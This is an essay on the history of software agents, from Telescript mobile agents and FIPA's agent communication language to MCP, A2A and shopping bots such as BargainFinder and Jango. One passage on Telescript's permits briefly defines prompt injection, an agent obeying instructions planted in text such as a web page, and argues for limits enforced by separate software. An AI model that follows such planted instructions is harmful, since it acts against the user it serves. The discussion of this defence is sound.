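Milojicic interviewed five specialists in 1999 for *Mobile agent applications*. One of them, Charles Petrie of Stanford University, disputed the argument about messages. He said General Magic had never shown that exchanging agents was more efficient than exchanging messages, and had assumed that bandwidth would stay scarce and that homes would connect through a telephone line used mainly for voice calls. Petrie noted that advocates had since narrowed their case to slow connections at the edge of the network, and that those connections were getting faster too.

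The argument is still sound when there is a lot of data and the user needs something unusual from it. Dag Johansen of the University of Tromsø told Milojicic that his group had sent agents of 5 to 6 kB to a terabyte-scale store of satellite images to filter them there. This used far less bandwidth than a conventional version of the same application. Even at 100 Mbit/s, a terabyte takes about 22 hours to transmit. But Johansen had found that once his group built real applications, their agents mostly made a single hop to one server.

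### PersonaLink, Magic Cap and the web

General Magic began as a project inside Apple in 1989 and became a separate company the next year. Besides Telescript, it developed Magic Cap, an operating system for handheld computers. The home screen was a drawing of an office with a desk, a telephone and a filing cabinet. Sony used Magic Cap in the Magic Link, and Motorola used it in the Envoy.

AT&T built its PersonaLink network on Telescript, and Magic Link owners could dial into it. Pen-Based Computing, a trade journal, explained that PersonaLink treated electronic mailboxes as places and that users did not need to stay connected while an agent worked. White reports that NTT, AT&T and Sony announced a joint venture in July 1995 to offer a Telescript service in Japan. In October, France Telecom announced a licence for Telescript. The company already ran Minitel, an online service with more than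 26,000 merchants.

The devices sold badly. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Envoy initially cost $1,500, and its data fees could be $400 or more a month on a slow radio network with patchy coverage. In May 1995 Stewart Alsop, the editor-in-chief of InfoWorld, called AT&T "an unreliable partner" because it was backing five or six other electronic services. In a column preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he wrote that General Magic was preparing to apply Telescript to the web, "although it is not clear how". AT&T later shut PersonaLink down.

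General Magic's licensing policy probably didn't help Telescript spread. In its *Telescript Language Reference* (1995), the company claimed that nobody else could write an interpreter for the language without violating its copyright, and said it was also seeking patents. It promised to license Telescript to everyone on equal terms. But a marketplace of travelling agents is useful only if many shops run the Telescript engine, and shops could put up a web server without needing a licence from any one company. By 1999 General Magic was working on agents that users talked to by voice, and it went bankrupt in 2002.

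This failure alone is weak evidence about mobile agents, because expensive devices and high data fees would have hurt any product. The academic systems that followed are a better test, because researchers could build them in Java, a widely available programming language, and run them on ordinary computers. *Is Code Still Moving Around?* (Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna, 2007) cites a count of 72 mobile-agent systems by 2000, or about one new system a month since 1994, but finds virtually no real-world applications.

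### Early doubts and a five-year forecast

Some of the doubts came from supporters of mobile agents. White cites *Mobile Agents: Are They a Good Idea?*, a report by Colin Harrison, David Chess and Aaron Kershenbaum of IBM, as making the case for programs that move while running. But Carzaniga and colleagues quote it as saying that other methods could do everything mobile agents could. Petrie, who described the three as proponents, said their experiment had shown promise only for real-time control and remote instruments. Chess later said that an agent visiting several computers would be "a way cool thing to play with", but admitted that he had "a hard time" finding any example that needed one.

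In March 1999 Danny Lange, who had led work on IBM's Aglets system, and Mitsuru Oshima published "seven good reasons" for mobile agents. In his interview with Milojicic that year, Lange gave reasons including lower network load, shorter delays and the ability to work while disconnected. He also conceded that ordinary client-server systems could do almost everything mobile agents could, and said he would not develop Aglets again. But he argued that agents were more flexible, because an application could move to another machine and continue running there.

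Lange's own forecast held up well. He recalled that researchers had spent years on elaborate hypertext systems before the web succeeded with a much simpler design that ignored most of their hard problems. He thought mobile agents might likewise turn up "disguised in operating systems or Web applications". Programs that update themselves and web pages that contain code fit that description, although they don't travel from host to host.

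Kotz and Gray (1999) of Dartmouth College made the boldest forecast. In *Mobile code*, written in April 1999, they predicted that nearly all major internet sites would be able and willing to host some form of mobile agent within five years. They reasoned that users would want information selected and presented in their own way, and that the main lines of the internet would improve much faster than users' own connections, most of which would offer at most 128 kbit/s to 1 Mbit/s. Information should therefore be filtered before it reached the slow part of the network. Users with portable devices would often be disconnected, so the filter would have to run without them. No site could write every filter its users wanted, so other people would supply the code. Code that needed several sites in succession would save time by going straight from one to the next.

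They were right about portable devices and the demand for personalized information, but they wrongly assumed that sites would run other people's code. David Kotz explained the difficulty himself a few months later. He told Milojicic that he ran a web server because he wanted people to see his content, but had no good reason to let their agents use his computer for their own purposes. He could imagine two solutions. One was a cooperative in which everyone hosted everyone else's agents. Dartmouth had tried to set one up, but it had only five participants so far. The other was a market in computing power. Cloud computing later created such a market, but its customers run their programs on machines they rent, and online shops still don't run those programs on their own servers.

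In August, Kotz and Gray (1999) published a milder version of the forecast in *Mobile Agents and the Future of the Internet*. They gave the date as "within a few years" and widened the claim to "mobile code or mobile agents". They named the lack of a killer application as the most important hurdle, and also noted that many sites depended on advertising, which an agent would not look at.

The April paper was a position paper written to provoke discussion, but it gave a clear deadline of April 2004, and its forecast was wrong. In *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research*, Kotz, Gray and Rus (2002) were already urging the field to shift its attention to mobile code in general. The main conference on mobile agents met for the last time that year. Gray's *Mobile Agents* (January 2004) had the subtitle "Overcoming Early Hype and a Bad Name".

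### Ten reasons for failure

At the same conference as Gray, Giovanni Vigna, who had built mobile agents himself, gave ten reasons for the failure in *Mobile Agents* (2004). He said that they usually performed worse than simpler methods and were difficult to design, develop and test. They also needed an engine on every host and a shared vocabulary, and neither existed. The other four reasons concerned security. It was unclear whose identity a host should check, since an agent has a developer, a sender and a previous host. An agent could not keep secrets, a host could "brainwash" it, and the system would be ideal for spreading worms. Roth (2004), in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents*, observed that malware was still the only mobile software agent in widespread use.

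In John's camera search, the agent arrives at the seventh shop carrying the best prices from the first six. That shop controls the computer on which the agent is running, so it can brainwash the agent by erasing the cheaper offers from its memory before sending it on. Chris's agent carries a Visa number, which a dishonest host could copy. A Telescript agent could check who operated a place before going there, but it had no comparable defence once it arrived. If John's own computer requests a price from each shop instead, no shop can alter another's answer.

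Carzaniga and colleagues thought security was arguably the primary reason mobile agents failed. Petrie thought it was secondary, because people had accepted the risk of macros in Word documents once they found them useful. Browsers support Petrie's view, since people let them run code from unfamiliar sites. But a browser's task is easier because it only has to protect the computer from the program, while a mobile agent also needs protection from the computer. Security probably mattered less than sites' lack of a reason to host agents, although better security would have made hosting easier to try.

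### What did the job instead

Most of the replacements were simpler than mobile agents. With web services, a program stays where it is and calls operations that another computer offers over the web. Browsers download JavaScript programs from a site and run them on the user's computer, which is how web-based mail and calendars work. Carzaniga and colleagues also point to database queries, which are small programs that a client sends to a server to run next to the data. Scripts and queries both move before they start running, so no engine has to pack up a half-finished program. Search engines removed the need to send agents out to look for documents.

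Most of White's scenes are now routine. John can look up the price of a camera on a comparison site that has already collected offers from many shops. Chris's airline monitors his flight and sends a notice to his phone. Mary can stream a film and order a pizza from an app, but she would still need some kind of assistant to arrange both every Friday without being asked.

White's forecast that people would shop, book and receive alerts through a network therefore gets the verdict *another route*. Much of this arrived within a few years, but not through the mechanism he predicted. Petrie correctly foresaw that web technologies would supplant agents. He told Milojicic that in 1998 he had given agent researchers a year to deploy useful commerce applications before that happened, and admitted that his timing might have been off.

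Byte's *Agents on the loose* (1994) suggested that Telescript would lead to tools that let people who knew nothing about programming create applications to find information for them. Language models made this practical about thirty years later.

Language-model agents also stay on a provider's servers and call remote tools, often through a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol. The size of the models makes travel even less attractive than it was in 1996. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 GB. Sending it over a 100 Mbit/s line would take about 11 hours, compared with 0.16 seconds for the shop's listings. An agent that has to search a large database can write and send a short query instead.

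### Were the permits right?

Former General Magic staff argue that the company got safety right and that today's developers have forgotten how to do so. Spellbound Productions' *Back to the Future* calls current AI agents "less safe than the ones we built in 1994". The essay praises Telescript because its engine enforced permits and authorities by fixed rules, so nobody had to trust the agent or its maker.

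The principle is sound, and it matters more for language models than it did for Telescript because a language-model agent is open to prompt injection, in which it follows instructions that somebody has planted in text it reads, such as a web page. A limit enforced by separate software still holds when that happens. White's rule that an agent may do only what its user, the place and the region all allow is also good, and so is making an agent share its allowance with the agents it creates. Later mobile-agent systems neglected some of this. Carzaniga and colleagues note that Telescript had built-in resource control, whereas Aglets, probably the most popular of the Java systems, had none built in.

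But permits protected against only some problems. If a mistake in Mary's agent made it order twenty pizzas, it could do so within its limits on time, size and computation. The order would also pass the pizza shop's check that the name on the Visa card matched the agent's authority. A spending limit would have stopped the order, and some current payment systems for agents have one. Such limits still don't ensure that a permitted action is the one the user wanted. An agent that may read files and send mail can send a confidential file to the wrong person without exceeding any permit.

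Spellbound Productions also overstates how far the current industry has neglected these questions when it says "almost entirely neglected". Developers commonly run agents in isolated environments with time limits, and Claude Code's permissions resemble White's limits on instructions. The essay says an AI agent usually fails when the user's phone loses its signal, but an agent on a provider's server can keep working while the phone is off. Its claim that Telescript effectively barred anonymous viruses is hard to assess because the network closed before many people had a reason to attack it.

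## The travel agent that bargains with other agents

An agent that never leaves its own computer still has to deal with programs on other computers, written by other people for their own purposes. In the 1990s the usual example was arranging a trip. New Scientist's *Software's special agents* (1994) opens with a reader who has less than a week before a holiday and has not booked a flight or a room. A software helper could search the travel agencies' systems for a holiday to suit someone who prefers walking to lying in the sun. It would have a record of the reader's favourite seat on each type of aeroplane and could send video footage of hotels to the office.

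Nwana and Ndumu described the promise in full in 1999, using the example of someone travelling from a town outside London to a city on the east coast of the United States. A secretary would normally call a human travel agent, who would contact airlines, hotels, railways and car-hire firms. Instead, a personal software agent would negotiate with the companies' own software agents and return an itinerary, with little or no human help. Each company's agent works for that company, so the traveller's agent has to bargain as well as look things up. Nwana and his colleagues at BT had built a demonstration system of this kind, and the 1999 review lists six problems that stood in the way of a real one.

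### Six problems in one trip

The travel agent must first find out which airlines and hotels offer services to programs, and where. In the systems of the 1990s, a facilitator kept a directory of services, like the yellow pages, and a name server supplied each service's network address. People had to compile and update these directories by hand. An agent that could find only the companies in its directory would miss a cheaper newcomer, which is just what its owner would want it to find.

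The agent also had to communicate with the airline. The internet could already carry its message, but most online information was in web pages meant for human readers. To extract a fare from a page, programmers used a "wrapper", a small program fitted to one site's layout. Some wrappers could learn a layout from examples, but they had to relearn it whenever the site changed.

Even a well-formed message is useless if the two programs use its terms differently. An ontology is a formal list of the concepts in a field and their relations. It would give both programs the same definition of a leg of a journey and the same list of fare types. If 40 travel companies each had their own vocabulary, translating between every pair would take 780 sets of translation rules, while translating each vocabulary into a shared ontology would take only 40. But the companies would first have to agree on the ontology,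 and Nwana and Ndumu expected this to be difficult even for a product as simple as cars. They also thought an ontology depended on the task. "First leg" has a clear meaning in a program that is helping to plan a trip, but may mean something else in any other program. They considered this perhaps the main obstacle of the six, and accused their field of avoiding it.

The airline's flight database was also a problem because it ran on older technology that wasn't designed to work with outside programs. The airline could rewrite the software, put a separate translator in front of it, or add code to handle agents' messages, but all three options took a lot of manual work.

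Once it has the timetables, the agent has to plan and coordinate the trip. It should book the flight and hotel before it considers local transport, and the taxi has to be there when the train arrives. Nwana and Ndumu thought this was the only problem on which researchers were doing well, since AI had established methods for planning.

The last problem was monitoring for events, such as a storm, a traffic jam or an airport strike, that can upset the plan after the agent has booked everything. News of such events comes in ordinary language, so they thought agents would need very rich ontologies to use it.

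They were gloomy about progress since 1994. Hardly any systems of cooperating agents were in real use, and a trial of one for air-traffic control in Sydney had ended, partly because of old software and politics. Three years earlier, Nwana had warned that an information-based company that did not invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) remarks that perhaps the companies that did invest were the ones that committed it.

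### A standard language for agents

Researchers planned to solve the communication problem with an agent communication language. One of the first, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), came from a project that the US defence research agency ARPA launched around 1990. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, later developed its own, FIPA ACL. Both languages drew on speech-act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle analysed how people do things by speaking, such as asking, promising or ordering. Every message therefore begins with a label for its type.

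In this invented example, which follows FIPA's format, the travel agent invites an airline's agent to offer a seat for less than £400:

```
(cfp
  :sender      (agent-identifier :name travel-agent)
  :receiver    (set (agent-identifier :name airline-sales))
  :content     "((action (agent-identifier :name airline-sales)
                   (sell-seat London Boston 1999-05-14))
                 (any ?price (and (= (fare London Boston) ?price)
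                                  (< ?price 400))))"
  :language    fipa-sl
  :ontology    air-travel
  :protocol    fipa-contract-net
  :reply-with  trip-17)
```

The type "cfp" is short for "call for proposals". The content consists of an action (selling a seat to Boston on 14 May) and a condition on the fare. The next two lines identify the language of the content and the ontology that defines terms such as "fare". The protocol line commits both agents to a fixed sequence. The airline's agent either proposes a fare or refuses to, the travel agent accepts or rejects the proposal, and if it accepts, the airline's agent reports whether it has sold the seat. The final line gives a label that the reply must carry.

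FIPA defined the meaning of each message type in a formal logic of beliefs and intentions. For instance, an agent was allowed to send an "inform" message about a fare only if it believed the fare was correct. But testers couldn't look inside another company's program to check its beliefs, so it was hard to tell whether an agent followed the standard.

Nwana and Ndumu took part in FIPA's work but found its language vague. Few designers knew the logic behind it, and Nwana and Ndumu's own demonstrations needed only a handful of the message types. They asked whether agents could do without typed messages if the standard covered only the steps of cooperation. The example above also relies on an "air-travel" ontology that somebody still had to write. Because FIPA had avoided the ontology issue, they thought its language was "bound to fail" or would at best have limited and short-lived success.

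Their forecast held. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025), a survey updated in 2026, reports that FIPA's standards never spread on the open web. An experimental network called Agentcities showed that even agents that complied with the standards could not work together without extra agreements between their developers. The standards also suited the web badly because FIPA's agents had to keep track of long conversations, while a web server can normally treat each request separately. Even so, work on agent communication languages did not peak as a share of computer science publications until 2003, four years after the warning.

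### Lucy, Pete and the clinic's web page

The best-known plan for ontologies appeared in Scientific American in May 2001. *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) proposed adding data to web pages in a form that programs could interpret. Tim Berners-Lee had invented the web, and James Hendler ran agent research at DARPA (formerly ARPA).

Their story is about medical appointments, but the task is much like booking a trip. Lucy's mother needs a series of physical therapy sessions. Lucy's agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent and looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that her mother's insurance covers. It then compares their free appointments with the diaries of Lucy and her brother Pete. Pete rejects the first plan because he would have to drive back across town in rush hour, and his agent repeats the search with stricter preferences. The second plan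 has a closer clinic and earlier times, with a note that Pete must move a few less important appointments.

The agents can do this because the clinic's page contains hidden markup that records, for example, that Dr. Hartman works there on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. The markup language, RDF, breaks such facts into triples of a thing, a property and a value, such as "flight 212 – departs from – Heathrow". Things and properties have their own web identifiers, so a program will not confuse a billing address with a street address. If one site uses "zip code" and another "postal code", an ontology can define the two as equivalent. Companies could therefore start with different vocabularies and link them later, which partly addressed the problem of agreement.

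Berners-Lee and colleagues imagined the clinic's office manager, who had never studied computer science, adding the markup with off-the-shelf software. Agents would not need artificial intelligence on the scale of HAL, the computer in the film *2001*. The markup would let machines comprehend documents and data, "not human speech and writings". They expected significant new functions "in the near future".

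### Why the agents were missing in 2007

Six years later, Hendler (2007), one of the three authors, reported in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?* that he found much research and talk but few real-world implementations. McBurney and Luck (2007), in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!*, replied that agent technologies were pervasive. The two positions are compatible, because many products can use techniques from agent research without any of them being an assistant like Lucy's. Ladd (2007), in *I’m Squinting… But No Agents So Far*, wanted that kind of assistant, a program that could reason about the world and pursue a goal over a long period without direct human control, and asked what had to happen before anyone could deploy one.

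One explanation is that site owners saw no benefit in adding the markup until useful agents existed, and developers could not build useful agents until enough sites had it. Petrova and colleagues regard this lack of incentive as the primary obstacle, and add that the logical methods could not handle the errors and contradictions on real web pages.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point out that OWL, the web's standard ontology language, clashes with ordinary databases. If an airline's database lists no Sunday flight, most programs treat the flight as nonexistent. Under OWL's rules, the missing entry means only that the flight's existence is unknown. The rules also do not let a program treat "Grand Hotel" and "Hotel Grand" as two hotels just because their names differ. These rules make sense on a web where no site has complete information, but they were awkward for developers whose business data followed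 the opposite assumptions.

The later history of markup supports the incentives explanation. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched Schema.org, a much simpler shared vocabulary. Sites had a reason to use it because search engines could then show details such as prices and ratings beside their links. By 2016 Schema.org markup was on more than 31% of web pages, according to Petrova and colleagues.

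Schema.org also helped to fulfil a smaller forecast from 2001, that airlines and hotels would send confirmations with markup so that schedules loaded directly into the traveller's diary. Gmail began to support this kind of markup in 2013, so the verdict on that forecast is *late*. The verdict on the main forecast, that agents would run errands across the web by reading markup, is *another route*, because the agents that can now do such errands mostly read the text written for people, which the article had set aside.

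### The same trip in 2026

Language models have removed most of the difficulties that came from material written for people. A model can read an airline's ordinary web page, find the fare and notice that it excludes luggage, even after the airline redesigns the page. It can tell from the rest of the request that "first leg" means the flight to Boston. Neither the airline nor the traveller has to supply an ontology. A model can also read a report of an airport strike, so monitoring needs a timer or an alert instead of the rich ontologies of 1999.

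Old software has become easier for agents to use for the same reason. In October 2024 Anthropic released Computer Use, which lets its model Claude control a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. OpenAI's browser agent Operator followed in January 2025. Such agents can use a booking system whose only interface is for people. Petrova and colleagues call this a fallback, and point out that it lacks the security boundary of an interface that checks which program is calling.

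A company that wants to serve agents directly can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. The company runs a small program, called an MCP server, that lists the tools agents can use. An airline's server might list a tool for searching flights, with a description in ordinary language and the details the tool requires, such as two airports and a date. The application that runs the model gives the model this list and passes the model's calls to the server, which returns the flights.

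MCP reduces the number of connectors needed, as a shared ontology was supposed to. Connecting 10 assistants to 200 travel services one by one could take 2,000 connectors, but with MCP it takes 210, one for each assistant and each service. Unlike a shared ontology, MCP standardizes the form of the exchange and leaves the model to interpret the words. In 1999 terms, an MCP server is a translator in front of the old flight database.

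Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, is closer to FIPA's language because it connects agents to one another. A hotel's agent publishes a file called an Agent Card at a standard location on its website. The card describes what the agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in. The travel agent then sends the hotel's agent a task, which moves through defined states such as submitted, in progress, awaiting input, completed or failed. If the hotel's agent needs to know whether the traveller wants breakfast, it can mark the task as awaiting input and ask in plain English. Nwana and Ndumu had raised a similar alternative, a standard for the steps of cooperation without a large set of message types.

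In August 2026 A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body for open standards, as A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced. The foundation's *Projects* page also lists Agent Skills, a format for reusable expertise, and AGENTS.md, a format for guiding coding agents. Both consist largely of instructions in ordinary language, whereas FIPA and the Semantic Web's designers thought programs would need formal languages.

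It is unclear how much agents use the new standards for travel. Petrova and colleagues report that MCP's public registry listed more than 3,000 servers by early 2026 and more than 50 organizations had deployed Agent Cards. These figures measure what is available and don't show how many trips anyone has booked. The survey dates A2A's move to the foundation to December 2025, about eight months too early, so its account of recent events calls for some caution.

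Finding services is still only partly solved. A travel agent can use an ordinary search engine, as a person would. But MCP's registry resembles the yellow pages of the 1990s, and an Agent Card helps only an agent that already knows which site to visit. Nwana and Ndumu wanted agents to learn for themselves which sources were cheap, reliable and up to date. Version 1.0 of A2A added signed Agent Cards, which let an agent verify who issued a card but don't guarantee that the hotel's agent gives honest answers.

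### Tests of planning and booking

Early language-model agents turned out to be weak at planning, a problem that had seemed well handled in 1999. TravelPlanner, a test that researchers at Fudan University, Ohio State University and elsewhere released in 2024, has 1,225 requests for trips with a budget and other conditions. An agent using GPT-4 produced a plan that met every condition only 0.6% of the time. It had trouble keeping track of several conditions at once. Another group then had the model translate each request into formal constraints and used a conventional solver to search for a plan, which raised the success rate above 90%. The solver belongs to a tradition of AI planning that agent researchers were already borrowing from in the 1990s.

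Booking on real websites is a different skill from bargaining. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that the model behind its Operator agent completed 87% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test whose 15 sites include Booking.com and Google Flights. Later that year, researchers at Ohio State University gave Operator 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and it completed about 61%. The score was lower partly because WebVoyager's tasks are easier. Models have improved a great deal since, so these early 2025 scores are a poor guide to the best agents of December 2026.

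An agent that is good at single bookings can still often fail on a long trip. If it gets each booking right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete six bookings without an error only 53% of the time. A person can correct a wrong hotel date before paying, but the prediction was that agents would arrange the itinerary with almost no human involvement.

### What became of the bargaining

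Ordinary travel booking still involves little negotiation between agents. An agent that buys a ticket through a website or an MCP server normally pays the fare the airline has set, as its owner would. Petrova and colleagues note that neither MCP nor A2A has built-in rules for pricing, trust or accountability, although payment companies have begun to supply some. FIPA's call for proposals specified how an offer leads to an acceptance. An A2A task can carry the same offer in plain English, but the two companies have to agree on what counts as a binding agreement.

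Even with a shared language, airlines would have needed a reason to haggle. An airline already adjusts its fares to demand and can show them to every customer, so it has to expect some gain before it lets a program bargain for a discount. Nwana and Ndumu assumed that all or most of the companies would profit from trading their services through bargaining, but did not explain why an airline would prefer this to posted fares.

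Many travellers had also stopped using human travel agents long before language models arrived. Microsoft launched Expedia in 1996, and sites like it let people compare and book flights themselves. The forecast that a program could turn one request into a trip gets the verdict *another route*. The forecast that it would do so by negotiating with airlines' and hotels' programs was *wrong* as of December 2026, at least for ordinary bookings.

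The diagnosis from 1999 held up much better, since today's developers have had to deal with all six problems in some form. But Nwana and Ndumu doubted that agents from different makers could ever work together without standard ontologies for each field, and they called hopes of open applications on the web naive until researchers had dealt with the issue. They were right that programs must share the meaning of their terms but wrong about the mechanism, because they did not foresee that a program could learn most of that meaning from ordinary text.

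### Are today's developers reinventing the wheel?

Complaints about forgotten research predate language models. In 1999, Nwana and Ndumu accused their colleagues of reinventing work from the 1970s and 1980s and giving old concepts new names.

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, makes the same charge against the current industry. IBM's example of "agentic AI" is a home energy system that coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances, which Botti considers an ordinary multi-agent system under a new name. Using one model to divide a job among others likewise resembles older work on hierarchical planning. Newcomers may therefore repeat old mistakes. Some groups of language-model agents, for example, have got stuck asking each other questions in a loop, and Botti thinks existing research on coordination could explain many such failures. But Botti grants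 that a language model can break down an arbitrary instruction, whereas older agents were limited to a fixed library of plans, and welcomes MCP as progress.

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, agree with Botti about the labels and give a more technical comparison. Agent researchers had developed the idea of an "artifact", an object in the agents' shared environment with formally defined operations. A shared document, for instance, could let agents write text or lock a section, and would itself enforce the rules. A language-model agent's tools have a similar purpose, but the model has to infer from a description when and how to use them. This makes the agent more adaptable but harder to predict and verify. If the model mistakes a tool that buys a seat for one that only reserves it, its call will be correctly formed, but the traveller will have paid for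 a ticket.

Petrova and colleagues think the older standards addressed the network when the bigger problem was the agents. In their view, agents could not reason well enough to do anything valuable, so nobody had much incentive to adopt complicated standards for connecting them. FIPA put the intelligence in the platform that connected agents, and the Semantic Web put it in the data. Language-model agents have it in the model, so MCP and A2A can be simple.

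The order of events supports this account. In 2006 Berners-Lee and two co-authors admitted that the Semantic Web remained largely unrealized, and argued that agents could flourish only once standards were well established. In fact, capable models came first and the successful standards followed. An early ontology for air travel would probably not have changed this, because the programs of 1999 still couldn't have read a strike notice or understood an unusual request.

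However, this does not answer Botti's complaint about ignorance of earlier work, since some of that work is useful again. The solver in the TravelPlanner experiment is one example, and ontologies may be another. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen suggest restricting a model's output to things that exist in an ontology, or having a separate reasoning program check its answers. A travel company could use such a check to reject a plan with a non-existent airport or a hotel stay that begins before the flight lands. The company would need definitions only for the facts it wants to check, so it would not have to wait for the industry to agree on a vocabulary.

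## Shopping agents and the shops that blocked them

A shopping agent can be useful without bargaining. It searches shops on a buyer's behalf, compares their posted prices and may also place the order. In the 1990s people called such a program a "shopbot". In Jim White's story of the camera search, the shops readily give a shopbot their prices. By the time he published the story in 1996, some real shops had already refused to give shopbots theirs.

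### BargainFinder and the nine music shops

In 1995 Andersen Consulting launched BargainFinder, the first online price-comparison agent. The user entered a CD's title and artist, and the program looked up the price in several online shops (Crowston and MacInnes, *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices*).

BargainFinder sent requests to nine shops, and a third of them blocked all its requests. *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce* (Guttman, Moukas and Maes), a survey from Maes's group at MIT, explains that the shops did not want to compete on price alone. Their websites offered other services, which BargainFinder's users never saw. But an equal number of little-known shops asked Andersen to include them.

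Both reactions fit an economic model by Kevin Crowston of Syracuse University. *Market-Enabling Internet Agents* (Crowston, 1996) predicted that agents could succeed with varied goods but that sellers of commodities or near-commodities would resist them. A particular CD is the same in every shop, so shoppers have little to compare except price. The model also assumes that the shop with the lowest price for one product has the lowest prices for all, in which case most shops gain nothing from a comparison. A shop that would always look expensive has little to lose by refusing to answer the agent, and if enough well-known shops refuse, people may stop using it. A little-known shop with low prices has few regular customers to lose by answering and could attract many new ones.

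Crowston checked the assumption in *Price Behavior in a Market with Internet Buyer's Agents* by collecting prices for 73 CDs from 15 sellers. One seller was the cheapest for 31 of the 55 albums it offered, while seven were never the cheapest. A few computer sellers were also consistently cheaper than the rest. The model predicted that shops in such a market would resist agents, yet many computer sellers cooperated with uVision, an agent for computer products, even though it regularly showed some of them to be expensive. Crowston found this surprising and suggested that they might still be learning how online competition worked.

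### What people expected shopping agents to do

Forecasters expected buyers' agents to search every shop and leave sellers with little power over prices. Searching takes a person time, so sellers can charge more than their cheapest rival and many buyers will still pay it. An agent can check many shops at once with almost no effort. Crowston argued that agents would in effect turn a diverse set of offers into an efficient market, and described price convergence as a common prediction in the literature on electronic commerce.

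Some of the enthusiasm came from Andersen itself, whose Pocket BargainFinder was a handheld device that let people check online prices while standing in a shop. Ed Gottsman, who thought of it, expected such information to disrupt retailing. In IT World Canada's *The Ultimate in Comparison Shopping*, he also said that shoppers would soon stop paying for goods in physical stores. That forecast was wrong, since most retail spending still takes place there. Gottsman admitted that some of the retailers Andersen advised found the prospect disturbing.

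### How ShopBot learned an unfamiliar shop

BargainFinder could not have searched every shop even with the shops' consent, because Andersen's programmers had to write a wrapper, a set of instructions for reading a site, by hand for each one. ShopBot, a prototype from the University of Washington, could write its own. Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld (1997), in *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, based it on three habits that online shops follow for the benefit of human customers. Shops make products easy to find, often with a search form. Each shop describes all its products in the same format, and it starts each description on a new line.

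Given only a shop's home page, ShopBot follows links to find forms and discards any that are clearly not for product searches, such as those asking for a customer's address. It uses the words beside each box to decide what to enter. It then searches for a few nonsense products to learn what the shop's "not found" page looks like. Next it searches for several popular products and counts each search as successful if the result doesn't match that page. If most of these searches fail, ShopBot rejects the form.

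The harder problem is finding the products on a page of results, which may also contain headings, advertisements and links. Doorenbos and his colleagues had hoped to identify products by their names or prices, but names also appear elsewhere on the page, and some shops give the price only on a separate page. ShopBot therefore uses the layout. It keeps the HTML tags (the codes that tell a browser how to display a page) and replaces all the words and numbers between them with "text". The following lines are from an invented shop.

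| Line in the page's code | Layout |
|---|---|
| `<p>Your search matched 2 items` | `<p>text` |
| `<li>Encarta 97 <b>$49.95</b>` | `<li>text<b>text</b>` |
| `<li>Encarta 97 Deluxe <b>$69.95</b>` | `<li>text<b>text</b>` |
| `<p>Your basket is <a href="/basket">empty</a>` | `<p>text<a>text</a>` |

The two products have the same layout, and no other line shares it. ShopBot can also compare several results pages and remove the headers and footers they share. It stores what it has learned and has to repeat the process only if the shop redesigns its site. When somebody wants a product, ShopBot queries all the shops at once and lists the offers, cheapest first.

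Doorenbos and colleagues found in preliminary studies that ShopBot helped people find better software prices and greatly reduced the time they spent shopping. The prototype could visit more than a dozen software and CD shops without understanding the language on their pages, but somebody had to give it a description of each new type of product, including popular examples and synonyms for terms such as "title". The average user couldn't write these descriptions, and even an expert had to investigate the shops first.

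The same paper expressed doubt that anyone could design markup expressive enough for everything on the web and simple enough for every site to adopt. Schema.org later succeeded by using much less expressive markup, which suggests the doubt was justified.

### From Jango to comparison sites that shops pay for

Etzioni and Weld co-founded Netbot to sell the technology. The University of Washington's *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on-line shopping* (June 1997) announced a test version of Netbot's agent, Jango, which compiled prices and reviews and could initiate an order. Guttman and colleagues credit Jango with a success rate of nearly 50% at navigating random sites, which was impressive for the time but far short of being able to search every shop.

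Jango also had a way around the blocking. BargainFinder's requests all came from Andersen's server, so shops could recognize and refuse them. The first version of Jango sent its requests from each customer's own browser, which made them look like ordinary visits. Guttman and colleagues wrote that this "solved" the problem, with the word in quotation marks, and called the method "aggressive interoperability". They concluded that a shop with a public catalogue could not keep agents out.

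Jango did not stay independent long enough to test that claim. The web portal Excite bought Netbot in October 1997 for $35 million, according to the encyclopedia article *Netbot*. Jango later became a server product, which ended the disguise, and Excite took over the list of shops it searched. BargainFinder shut down.

Comparison sites did become popular, but most of them relied on the shops' cooperation. Shops sent the sites their catalogues as data files and usually paid a fee for each customer who clicked through, so the sites earned their money from sellers instead of buyers. This arrangement made the sites much easier to run than ShopBot, because nobody had to work out a shop's layout, and it gave shops a reason to take part. It also let a shop stay out by not sending its prices. Google launched a free product search in 2002, made it a paid service for shops in 2012, and brought back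 some free listings in 2020.

### eBay and Bidder's Edge

Auctions led to an early court case about such programs. Bidder's Edge ran a website where people could search many auction sites at once. It used a program to collect eBay's listings for its own database of auctions, making about 100,000 requests a day. The two companies tried to negotiate a licence but could not agree on how the program should search. In late 1999 eBay blocked the addresses the requests came from, and Bidder's Edge got around the block by sending its requests through other computers.

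In May 2000 a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using automated programs on eBay's site without permission. The judge relied on trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with someone else's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. Bidder's Edge accounted for at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, but the judge was concerned that other companies would do the same if the court allowed it, and that together they could overload the system. Bidder's Edge closed its site in early 2001 and settled the case.

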